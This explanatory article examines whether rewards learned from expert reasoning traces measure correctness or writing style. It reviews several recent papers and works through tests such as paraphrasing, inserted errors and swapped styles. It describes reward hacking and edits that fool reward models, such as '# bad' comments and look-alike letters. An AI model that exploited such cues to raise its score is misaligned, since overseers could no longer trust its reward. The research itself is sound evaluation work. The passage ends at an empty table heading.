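# Testing whether learned reasoning rewards track correctness or style

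## Why might a reward learned from expert traces measure style?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For a sum or a small program, a few lines of code can compute the reward by checking the final answer. Many other tasks have no such checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis. However, there are examples of good expert work on these tasks, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from such examples. Several groups have recently applied it to the written reasoning of language models.

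A reward learned from expert traces is fitted to score expert text above text from the model in training. Expert text should be correct more often, but it also differs in wording, layout, length and notation, and nothing in the basic training procedure stops the reward from relying on those differences. If the reward relies on style, a model trained against it will learn to write like the expert and may reason no better than before. Examining the reward first takes much less time and compute than discovering this after a full training run.

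### Traces, experts, policies and discriminators

A *trace* is the reasoning that a person or model writes to reach an answer, together with the answer. An *expert trace* comes from a human expert or a stronger model and serves as a demonstration. The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the learned reward scores its traces.

Suppose the problem is to find how many rolls remain after a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. An expert trace might read: "Let us take this step by step. The baker has 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18 rolls remain. The answer is 18." The policy might write: "4*12=48; 48-30=18. Ans 18." Both traces contain the same two valid calculations and reach the same answer, but a reader who had seen a few dozen traces from each source could immediately tell which one came from the expert.

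A *discriminator* is a classifier that takes in a trace and returns the probability that it came from the expert. The training procedure turns that probability into a reward. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, built a discriminator for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with solutions written by people. Their discriminator is a language model with a final layer that returns a number for every token (a word or a fragment of one), so the policy receives a score at each point of its trace.

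Some authors call the discriminator a *critic*. In Cai and colleagues' method, the critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for picking correctly, and the policy receives one when the critic picks wrongly. Because the critic compares only the answers, not the reasoning that led to them, any style it learns is the style of the answers.

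The same construction can also be used when style is part of the goal. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small chat models against a discriminator that separated their replies from those of GPT-5-Chat. They conclude that their method captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics" better than ordinary fine-tuning does. The evidence is indirect. Their models shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than the fine-tuned models did, yet a GPT-4o judge gave them higher marks. Capturing style is a success for a chat model meant to resemble its teacher, but it would be a warning sign in a reward meant to measure reasoning.

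### What the best discriminator computes

The mathematics predates its use on language. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. They also worked out what the second network converges to if it has unlimited capacity and data.

Fix a problem, and let τ be one possible trace. Write pE(τ) for the probability that the expert produces it and pθ(τ) for the probability that the policy does. The discriminator's output D(τ) should be high on expert traces and low on policy traces, so training maximises

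average of log D(τ) over expert traces + average of log(1 − D(τ)) over policy traces.

The trace τ contributes pE(τ) log D(τ) + pθ(τ) log(1 − D(τ)) to this sum. Differentiate with respect to D(τ), set the result pE/D − pθ/(1 − D) to zero, and the best discriminator comes out as

D*(τ) = pE(τ) / (pE(τ) + pθ(τ)).

Fanconi and colleagues carry this formula over to reasoning traces and take as their reward the *logit* of the discriminator, log D − log(1 − D). Put D* into the logit, and the denominators cancel:

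reward(τ) = log( pE(τ) / pθ(τ) ).

This expression has no term for correctness. A trace scores above zero whenever the expert produces it more often than the policy does, whatever the reason. That is appropriate in the counterfeiting case, because a banknote is genuine if and only if it comes from the right source. But the validity of a calculation does not depend on who wrote it, so origin is at best a proxy for validity.

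Comparing traces in pairs, as many recent systems do, does not change the result. The discriminator receives two traces of the same problem, one from the expert and one from the policy, and has to identify the expert's. The odds that τ is the expert's and τ′ the policy's, rather than the reverse, are pE(τ)pθ(τ′) to pE(τ′)pθ(τ), and the logarithm of those odds is the log ratio of τ minus the log ratio of τ′. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal pairwise score is log(pE/pθ) plus a constant that depends only on the problem. The constant drops out in training because the usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), ranks several traces of one problem against each other.

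Ma and colleagues illustrate the reward with two kinds of response, A and B, and describe A as the correct kind. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time, so A's reward is higher than B's by log 16, or 2.77. The difference would be the same if A were instead the responses that open with a pleasantry.

A policy trained on the log ratio can adopt the expert's phrasing more easily than the expert's ability, so it will probably close the differences in phrasing first. The log ratio would still be defensible if training ran to its end, because the policy's distribution would then equal the expert's. The discriminator could do no better than ½ on any trace, and the policy would have the expert's accuracy as well as the expert's phrasing. But a policy that lacks the expert's ability never reaches that point, so the order in which it closes the differences matters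 in practice.

Real discriminators also fall short of D*. Almost every trace is unique, so a discriminator can't estimate the probability of a whole trace directly and has to generalise from features that separate the two sources. Detecting that "4 × 12 = 46" is wrong in effect requires multiplication, which is harder for a network than matching a string such as "Let us take this step by step". This difference in difficulty is presumably greater when the discriminator is weaker than the policy. In their main example, Fanconi and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to score an 8-billion-parameter policy, whereas Cai and colleagues argue that the critic should be at least as capable as the policy.

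### Splitting the score into correctness and style

Suppose now that the discriminator can see just two things about a trace: whether its answer is right, and whether it contains a harmless phrase such as "Let us take this step by step". Suppose also that within each source the two are independent, i.e. the expert uses the phrase equally often in right and wrong traces, and so does the policy. Each probability is then a product of two, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

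reward = log( pE(correctness) / pθ(correctness) ) + log( pE(style) / pθ(style) ).

Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and the policy 60%, and the phrase appears in 90% of expert traces and 5% of policy traces. With natural logarithms, a right answer contributes log(0.95/0.60) = +0.46 and a wrong one contributes log(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. The phrase contributes log(0.90/0.05) = +2.89 when it is present and log(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 when it is absent.

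| Trace | Share of expert traces | Share of policy traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the phrase | 85.5% | 3% | +3.35 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 4.5% | 2% | +0.81 |
| Right, without the phrase | 9.5% | 57% | −1.79 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 0.5% | 38% | −4.33 |

A wrong trace in the expert's style scores higher (+0.81) than a right trace in the policy's style (−1.79). The reward does respond to correctness, since a correct answer adds 2.54 points with or without the phrase. But the phrase adds 5.14 points, so a policy that starts with a wrong trace without the phrase gains about twice as much by changing its opening sentence as by fixing its arithmetic.

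Style rarely depends on one conspicuous phrase that could be found and deleted. Suppose a mark appears in 60% of expert traces and 40% of policy traces, a difference too small to notice by eye. Adding the mark to a trace that lacks it changes the score by 0.81. Adding four independent marks of this kind changes it by 3.24, which is more than correctness does, and two language models differ in far more than four habits.

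Once the policy's accuracy reaches the expert's 95%, the correctness part of the reward is log 1 = 0 for right and wrong traces alike, so an updated discriminator can reward only style. If the policy is right 99% of the time, it makes fewer errors than the expert, so a wrong answer contributes log(0.05/0.01) = +1.61 and a right one −0.04. A discriminator frozen at an earlier stage keeps its old values, which causes other problems. The ratio measures resemblance to the expert, so its correctness part favors correct answers only while the expert is more accurate than the policy.

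### Style, right answers and right reasoning

"Right" in the example meant that the final answer matched the known one. This is *answer correctness*, and problems where a program can check it are called *verifiable problems*. *Reasoning correctness* also requires every step to be valid. A trace that reads "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 30 = 18" arrives at the baker's 18 rolls through two mistakes that cancel. It has answer correctness without reasoning correctness, and a reward for reasoning ought to penalise it. Most studies check only the answer, because checking the steps takes a careful person or a second model that may itself be unreliable.

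*Style* means the features of a trace, such as wording, layout, length and notation, that can change without affecting whether its reasoning is valid. We can test whether a feature is style by changing only that feature and rechecking each step. If every step is as valid as before, the feature is style. This test works well for replacing "×" with "*".

The assumption that style is independent of correctness holds less well for some habits. Suppose the expert habitually ends with "Check: 18 + 30 = 48". Deleting the line leaves a valid trace, so the line is style by the definition. But a writer who really checks will catch some errors, so the line is also evidence that the answer is right. The score still splits into two parts, but the style part now depends on correctness and gives some information about it. A reward that uses this information is not necessarily at fault. It becomes so when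 the policy learns to write the line without doing the check, because the line then still raises the reward even though it no longer goes with right answers.

Length and the amount of working shown can also affect both style and correctness. A policy that writes only "48 − 30 = 18" has made no invalid step, but it has left one out. Whether that omission is a matter of taste or a defect in the reasoning depends on who has to follow it. Cai and colleagues also trained on poetry, where style is a large part of what one wants to reward. The distinction between style and correctness is clearest in arithmetic, where it is also easiest to test.

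One of Fanconi and colleagues' four aims is a reward that favours traces "more likely correct, not only matching expert style", and they list as a limitation that learned rewards can overfit to superficial cues. The log ratio doesn't guarantee such a reward, so they have to rely on experiments to show that they met the aim.

### The precedent in robotics

Engineers training robots by imitation encountered the same fault some years earlier, in a setting where it was easier to see. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to distinguish camera images of a human operator's demonstrations from images of the robot's attempts, and uses its output as the robot's reward. Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task.

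One task was to lift a red block, which a strengthened version of GAIL learned to do well. When the team added two irrelevant blocks to the table, the method's score fell to about 30 out of a possible 200. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It classified any attempt that began with one of those layouts as "expert" and any other as "robot", whatever the arm then did. Performance also fell when the gripper's colour differed between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts.

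Two of their checks go beyond showing a correlation. In the first, they started the robot's training episodes from the same layouts as the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use block positions to tell expert images from robot images. The same algorithm then did much better, which shows that the positions had caused the problem. In the second, they replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave a reward of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every robot image. Although the oracle classified the images perfectly, it worked poorly as a reward. On the plain lifting task, the robot scored about half as high as it did with the team's corrected method, and with the extra blocks it made no progress. High accuracy at telling expert from learner is therefore not evidence that a discriminator makes a good reward.

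A third check used 25 fresh demonstrations. The discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the fresh ones below ½, classing them as the robot's. This check shows when a discriminator has memorised details of its training demonstrations. For text, it would miss the more likely fault, which is rewarding the expert's phrasing, because fresh expert traces share that phrasing and would also score well for it.

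Żołna and colleagues also describe the drift that the split score predicts. As the robot's behaviour approaches the expert's, the relevant features separate the two less well, and the discriminator relies more on the irrelevant ones. Randomly distorting the images helped, but the strengthened GAIL still failed with it, and the researchers point out that regularisation cannot stop a network from using a systematic difference. They penalised the discriminator whenever it could tell expert from robot in the opening frames, before either had done anything. With this penalty, the robot earned about 180 points on the task with extra blocks. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports a later case in which the demonstrations and the agent's attempts had different video backgrounds. An earlier method's discriminator gave the agent's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's, and the agent received almost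 no positive signal.

The parallel with language is limited because a robot cannot change the colour of its gripper or the place where a block starts. A reward that depends on these things is useless to the robot, and training visibly stalls. A language model writes every word that the discriminator reads, so it can adopt the expert's phrases and earn all of the reward for style. In text, the likely symptom is therefore that the reward rises while accuracy does not, which is harder to notice without answers to check against.

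### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a reward measures style rather than correctness before they train a policy on it. Most published tests examine other kinds of reward model, trained on human preferences or on labels for each step, so it matters which kind a result comes from. The two-feature reward from the table is a convenient first example.

*Correlation with known answers* tests whether correct traces score higher than incorrect ones on problems with known answers. The example reward passes this test. A random correct trace from the policy outscores a random incorrect one about 95% of the time, because the policy uses the phrase so rarely that style barely affects the comparison.

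The *paraphrase* test rewords a correct trace without changing its steps and checks whether the score stays the same. The example reward fails this test because dropping the phrase lowers a correct trace's score from +3.35 to −1.79.

*Inserted errors*, or *corruptions*, are deliberate mistakes added to an expert trace whose text is otherwise unchanged. They should lower the score, and they do, from +3.35 to +0.81, so the reward passes this test too.

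*Swapped styles* pairs a correct trace in the style of the policy or another model with an incorrect trace in the expert's style. The example reward gives the incorrect trace a higher score every time.

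## Does the reward correlate with correctness on held-out problems?

Testing for correlation requires verifiable problems that the discriminator has never trained on. The tester samples several traces for each problem from the policy, checks the final answers (but not the steps) with a program, and compares the results with the learned reward's scores.

The problems have to be new because a discriminator can memorise its training examples, as the robot's discriminator memorised the positions of the blocks. The traces should also all come from the same source. In the two-feature example, the phrase appears in 90% of expert traces and 5% of policy traces. If the correct traces came from the expert and the incorrect ones from the policy, a reward that responded only to the phrase would rank the correct trace higher in 92.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. Among the policy's own traces, where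 the phrase is equally common in correct and incorrect ones, the same reward would do no better than chance.

### Measures of agreement

There are several ways to summarise the comparison, and a reward can look good on one and poor on another. *Pearson correlation* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. When one of the two quantities is a yes/no label, it reduces to

r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

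where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of correct and incorrect traces, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of traces that are correct. The last factor makes the correlation depend on how accurate the policy is. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect traces form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If half of the traces are correct, r is 0.45. If 95% are correct, r is 0.21, although the reward separates right from wrong exactly as well as before. It is therefore risky to compare correlations between policies of different accuracy.

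*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the share of correct traces or on the scale of the scores. But it weighs all pairs equally, so a few incorrect traces with extremely high scores hardly lower it. A policy trained on the reward would learn to produce those traces more often.

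To compute the *expected calibration error* of the discriminator's probabilities, the tester sorts the traces into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct traces, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. This matters if someone intends to read an output of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, but it is a poor measure of how well the discriminator ranks traces. A discriminator that returned 0.6 for every trace of a policy with 60% accuracy would have no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. Training doesn't need calibrated scores either. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of traces and divides by its standard deviation, so an error that shifts or stretches all the scores equally has no effect.

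*Best-of-N gain* is the most practical of these measures. For each problem, the tester keeps the highest-scoring of N traces and compares the accuracy of the kept traces with the accuracy of a random pick. This procedure is also called reranking. For N = 2 the gain on a single problem has a simple formula. The choice matters only when one trace is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if the policy solves the problem with probability p. A random pick is then right half of the time, and the reward's pick is right with probability A, the AUROC among traces of that problem. So

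gain = 2p(1 − p)(A − ½).

A perfect reward raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on a problem the policy solves half the time, but by only 9 points on one it solves 90% of the time. A small gain can therefore mean either that the reward is poor or that the policy's answers to the same problem rarely differ in correctness.

### Comparing traces of the same problem

A reward can correlate with correctness just because it is higher on easy problems, even if it doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect traces of the same problem. Suppose half of the test problems are easy, with 90% of traces correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. A reward that gives +1 to every trace of an easy problem and −1 to every trace of a hard one has a correlation with correctness of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.81 over all traces. Its best-of-N gain is zero, because all traces of a given problem have the same score.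 A policy trained on it with GRPO would learn nothing for the same reason.

The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for each problem and average the results, or to subtract each problem's average score before computing a correlation. Problems on which every trace is right, or every trace is wrong, then drop out. If the policy is 90% accurate, few problems may remain.

Length and format call for similar care. If wrong attempts tend to ramble, a reward that merely favours short traces will correlate with correctness. Dividing the total reward by the number of tokens does not cure this, since the discriminator may still have learned to give lower scores per token to long traces. One solution is to compare only right and wrong traces of similar length and identical format. Another is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely the reward and correctness are related once a third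 feature, such as format, has had its share:

(r_RC − r_RF · r_CF) / √((1 − r_RF²)(1 − r_CF²)).

Here r_RC is the correlation of reward with correctness, r_RF that of reward with format, and r_CF that of correctness with format.

### Correlations on grade-school arithmetic

Fanconi and colleagues have published two versions of their study, with different training procedures and results. The first, from October 2025, uses a reward learned from the human solutions in GSM8K. For a Llama3.1-8B policy, the reward's correlation with answer correctness was 0.27, rising to 0.30 with a discount that gives later tokens more weight. The rise makes sense because the discriminator has read more of the trace by the later tokens. The reward correlated more weakly with format.

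These correlations are positive but not strong. If half of the traces were right, and the scores of right and wrong traces followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.27 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. A wrong trace would then outscore a right one in about a third of such pairs. The first version also describes normalising rewards within each prompt. If the correlations used the normalised scores, differences in problem difficulty did not inflate them.

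The results look less favourable for the smaller Llama3.2-3B. With the discount, the reward's correlation in the published chart appears to be 0.38 with correctness, 0.38 with a strict format check and 0.39 with whether the answer is an integer. Without the discount, the correlation with correctness is slightly higher than the other two, at about 0.33 against 0.29 and 0.28.

This tie is hard to interpret because format and correctness are themselves related on GSM8K. Its answers are whole numbers, so any non-integer answer is wrong, and a checker may miss a correct answer outside the expected tags. If format and correctness correlate at 0.5, a reward that correlates at 0.38 with each has a partial correlation with correctness of 0.24. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.14. In both cases, the partial correlation with format is the same as with correctness, because the reward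 correlates equally with each. These figures are therefore not evidence that the reward for Llama3.2-3B tracks correctness more closely than format.

Reranking in the first version also gave a mixed result. Fanconi and colleagues found no significant gain from using the reward to choose among samples from Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. This result alone does not show whether the reward failed to rank Qwen's traces by correctness or the samples left little room for improvement.

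### Reranking gains in the revised version

The revised version, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has much better results, but it also trains the discriminator differently. A policy trace now counts as a positive example when its final answer matches the expert's, and as a negative example otherwise. On problems where the expert is nearly always right, this labelling is close to training on correctness labels. A correlation with correctness on held-out problems then shows that the discriminator generalises from those labels. It is much weaker evidence that a reward trained only to distinguish expert text from policy text would track correctness.

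The experiments cover GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, with up to ten options each) and MedReason (medical examination questions). Language models generated the expert traces for MMLU-Pro and MedReason. For each dataset, Fanconi and colleagues trained three policies, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each with three kinds of reward. A sparse reward scores only the end of the trace, an interval reward scores every fifteenth token, and a dense reward scores every token. In each of the 27 resulting settings, they sampled 16 traces per problem from the trained policy and kept the one with the highest average reward.

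Reranking raised accuracy in 26 of the 27 settings. The exception was Llama3.1-8B with a sparse reward on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Many of the gains are small, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without reranking overlap in 18 settings. Comparing the intervals understates the evidence somewhat, because both figures come from the same samples and accuracy almost always rose, whereas a useless reward would lower it about as often as raise it.

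The largest gain shows why the starting accuracy matters. Reranking with a dense reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.4 points, from 38.4% to 55.7%. But training against that reward had left the policy far behind ordinary fine-tuning on the same expert traces, which reached 70.1%, and reranking made up only about half of the difference. The same policy with a sparse reward had 85.8% accuracy and gained just 3.0 points. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.71 for the dense reward and 0.70 for the sparse one, but the dense reward had the larger gain despite a calibration error of 45 points, compared with 8 for the sparse reward.

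Across all 27 settings, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. These values appear to pool traces from all problems, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty. Tests on a common set of samples, drawn from models fine-tuned on the expert traces, give a rough estimate of this effect. On GSM8K, using the sparse reward for Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two samples raised accuracy by 6.0 points from 70.1%. By the formula for N = 2, this requires an average AUROC of at least 0.64 within problems, so that reward does tend to rank correct traces above incorrect ones for the same problem. On MMLU-Pro, the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by −0.1 points at N = 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5 within problems, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.60. Pooling easy and hard problems would produce a gap of this kind, though the pooled figure may come from a different set of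 samples.

Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is a useful baseline because it needs no reward. With two samples, voting cannot help, and selection by the learned reward usually did better. With 16 samples from the fine-tuned models, voting beat selection by the reward in 13 of 18 comparisons on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro and lost the other five. Weighting the votes by the reward changed the result of plain voting by between −0.3 and +2.2 points. So the reward often held some, but not much, information about correctness that the vote did not.

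Fanconi and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the best accuracy on validation problems, which they measured using known answers. This selection isn't possible for a task without a checker, so a reward trained for such a task might be worse than the published figures suggest.

### Why t = 87.43 is not an effect size

To explain why reranking works, the revised version plots the scores of correct and incorrect traces for Qwen3-4B with an interval reward on MMLU-Pro, and reports t = 87.43 with p < 0.001. The t-statistic is the difference between the two average scores divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of traces grows. With enough traces, even a slight real difference will produce a large t.

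A t of 87.43 can reflect a large or small separation, depending on the sample size. If half the traces were correct and the scores were normally distributed, 16,000 traces would put the average scores of correct and incorrect traces 1.38 standard deviations apart, with an AUROC of 0.84. With 160,000 traces, the same t would correspond to a distance of 0.44 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.62. Fanconi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.842 for this setting, which, unlike the t-value alone, shows that the separation is substantial. The usual t-test also assumes that traces are independent, but sixteen attempts at the same question are not, so the t-value is larger than it should be.

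### How a reward that prefers style can pass

The two-feature reward passes this test even though it favors the phrase. A correct trace scores lower than an incorrect one only when it lacks the phrase (−1.79) and the incorrect one has it (+0.81). Among the policy's own traces, 95% of the correct ones lack the phrase and 5% of the incorrect ones have it. The reward therefore misorders 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of pairs of correct and incorrect traces, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

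If the phrase were common enough to appear in half of the policy's traces, the same reward would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training the policy on the reward would make the phrase more common, so an AUROC measured before training describes traces that the policy will soon stop producing.

Best-of-N selection can reveal the fault earlier if the tester tries several values of N. The highest score in a large group often belongs to an unusual trace, so selection picks out the rare traces that contain the phrase. The table compares the example reward with a reward that contains only the correctness part, and assumes that the policy solves each problem 60% of the time.

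| Traces per problem | Accuracy with the correctness part alone | Accuracy with the example reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 90.8% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 82.6% |

In groups of two traces, the rewards are hard to tell apart. In groups of 16, the example reward picks a wrong trace 17% of the time, although nearly every group contains a correct one.

One of the rewards in Fanconi and colleagues' revised version behaves a little like this. On MMLU-Pro, the sparse reward for Llama3.1-8B gained 2.8 points when used to choose between two samples from the fine-tuned model, 2.1 points with three, 2.0 with five and 1.4 with eight. With 16 samples it lost 0.2 points. Meanwhile, the gain from majority voting rose from 0.6 to 7.6 points, so correct answers were available among the samples. The decline is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, and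 style is only one possible cause. Still, something other than correctness seems to determine which traces score highest, and an AUROC would not have shown that.

A tester who already suspects a particular feature can check it more directly by fitting the score to correctness and the feature together. In the example, the fit gives 2.54 points for a right answer and 5.14 for the phrase, however rare the phrase is. Separate correlations would wrongly suggest that correctness matters more, because on the policy's traces the example reward correlates at 0.74 with correctness and 0.67 with the phrase. This is a reason to be cautious about the weak format correlation for Llama3.1-8B in the first version. If nearly all of that model's traces followed the format, the correlation would be weak even for a reward that heavily penalized a broken format. However, a fit can only include features that the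 tester has thought of.

### What rePIRL reports about its reward

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also learned a reward for reasoning from expert traces in *rePIRL*, but they have published much less about the reward itself. They collected four traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. They then trained a model to score each token, raising the average score on expert traces and lowering it on the policy's failed attempts. They call the result a process reward model, although it learns from whole traces without labels for individual steps.

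Most of the evidence in the paper is about the policy's accuracy. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 33.5% with the learned reward and 31.7% when the same algorithm used only a check of the final answer. But the policy trained with the learned reward also received a reward for correct answers, and the learned reward had just one twentieth of that reward's weight. Adding the learned reward helped a little, but the comparison does not show which features of a trace the learned reward responds to.

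Two other experiments removed the reward for correct answers, and the policy still improved. In one, Qwen2.5-3B gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In the other, Wu and colleagues froze the learned reward and used it to train a fresh Qwen3-4B policy, which became nearly as accurate as one trained on checked answers. They added a separate reward for format to prevent reward hacking, i.e. raising the score without doing the task better. These results make it unlikely that the reward measured style alone, but the experiments required the full training runs that testing a reward beforehand is supposed to avoid.

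Apart from measuring policy accuracy, Wu and colleagues tested the reward in one way. They used Qwen3-4B to sample answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept the answer with the highest average score per token. Accuracy rose with the number of samples and stayed above majority voting throughout. This is evidence that the reward can rank attempts at the same problem. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Majority voting is also a weak baseline on problems this hard. The untrained model solved 6% of them, and when right answers are that rare, the most common answer will usually be wrong. Wu and colleagues do not report the reward's AUROC, calibration error or correlation with correctness, and they do not compare it with length or format.

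Wu and colleagues also used known answers to help train the reward, as Fanconi and colleagues did in their revised version. They checked each policy trace and added the correct ones to the expert examples, so only failed attempts remained as negative examples. Without this step, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as training on the answer check alone. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the exact match may be a coincidence. Even so, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the expert's reasoning and how much from the checked answers.

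## Does the score stay the same when a correct trace is reworded?

The paraphrase test starts with traces whose steps a tester has checked. Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because a trace can reach a correct answer through mistakes that a paraphraser would fix. A language model rewords each trace, and the tester confirms that the new version keeps every step and number, then scores both versions with the learned reward. Because the reasoning is the same in both, any difference in score comes from the wording.

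The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, and a change of 0.3 could be large or negligible. It becomes interpretable as a share of the gap between correct and incorrect traces of the same problems:

ratio = change in score after rewording / (average score of correct traces − average score of incorrect traces).

In the two-feature example, dropping the phrase lowers the score by 5.14 points and the gap is 2.54, so the ratio is about 2. Even a low ratio for one feature isn't always safe, because the effects of several features add up.

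The tester should report the typical size of the score changes as well as their average. If rewording raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average change is zero, but the order of the traces within a group may be quite different, and GRPO trains the policy on that order.

The result also depends on what the paraphraser changes. If it turned "After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18 rolls remain" into "Once the baker has sold 30, there are 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left" but kept "Let us take this step by step", the example reward would not change. Rewriting expert traces in the policy's usual style is a more demanding test, because the discriminator learned from the differences between those two styles.

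### Preference reward models

Several published tests of this kind examine reward models that predict which of two responses people would prefer. RewardBench, a standard benchmark for such models, pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *rePIRL*) altered these pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, then measured how often ten leading reward models still scored the better response higher.

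Seven of the ten models dropped by between 8 and 16 percentage points when the prompt and both responses were paraphrased. The table shows how various changes affected one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in half of the words | 91% | 84% |
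| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics only) | 95% | 73% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better program, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% | 22% |
| Each program followed by the other one | 93% | 15% |

The last two changes lower accuracy below the 50% that guessing would give. One attaches false verdicts to the programs, and the other adds code after the final return statement, where it never runs. The below-chance accuracies in *reWordBench* come from misleading or extreme changes like these, and paraphrasing lowers accuracy much less.

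The paraphrase result has limited relevance to reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues did not paraphrase the mathematics and code problems, and they told the paraphraser to keep the text's style, so the style changed too little for a test of style. They also checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect altered meaning.

Rewording both responses can also hide a preference for one style. In the two-feature example, removing the phrase from every policy trace raises the reward's ranking accuracy from about 95% to 100%. Each trace that had the phrase loses 5.14 points, but a tester who looked only at rankings would conclude that the reward is robust. Wu and colleagues also report raw scores, which changed drastically under some alterations that hardly affected accuracy.

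Exchanging the answer formats avoids this problem because it changes the two responses in opposite directions. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better response always puts its answer in a typeset box and the worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. After the exchange, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 91% to 71%, while that of InternLM2-20B, a model from another developer, stayed at about 95%. The Skywork models evidently used the format to help pick the better response, much as the example reward uses the phrase.

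Accuracy can also rise after an irrelevant edit. One model identified the better Python program in 70% of pairs, and in 91% when the comment "# bad" followed every line of both programs. The comment doesn't indicate which program is better, so the rise is as much a sign of instability as a fall would be.

### Process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested reworded mathematical solutions on two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which score each step of a solution. GPT-4o did the rewording. In one example, it changed "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together" and left the sum 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 unchanged.

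Most scores changed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording lowered the average score by 0.01 for the Qwen model and 0.02 for the Skywork model, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. Removing redundant words lowered the average by 0.01 for Qwen and 0.04 for Skywork.

The changes look less uniform when compared with the effect of an error. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork model's by 0.15. Shortening a solution therefore lowered the Skywork model's score about a quarter as much as this error did.

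The checking procedure may have made both models look more stable than they are. GPT-4o judged whether each rewording had preserved the mathematics, but people reviewed only the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5. If faulty pairs are more likely to be removed when the change is large, the remaining changes will be too small on average. Having people check a random sample without knowing the scores is safer.

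Tiwari and colleagues also reworded traces from a policy they had trained against a smaller Skywork process reward model, and these scores changed much more. Training had raised the average score on 2025 AIME problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the traces lowered it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169 points, or 43% of the gain, to style.

That share is approximate because the comparison does not include reworded traces from the untrained policy. Without them, we cannot separate the effect of removing the trained policy's style from the effect of adding GPT-4o's. Still, the contrast with the earlier result suggests that a reward can be stable on ordinary traces but respond strongly to styles that emerge during training. The difference in model size may explain some of the contrast.

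Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made narrower changes and tested more models in *EST-PRM*. They collected 4,687 solutions written by a Llama model, having inserted an error into about half of the initial set. They then added restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", reordered steps that do not depend on each other, or began steps with confident phrases such as "Clearly" and "By definition". The table shows how much each change reduced the correlation between the score and answer correctness.

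| Process reward model | Correlation before | Loss from restatements | Loss from reordering | Loss from confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
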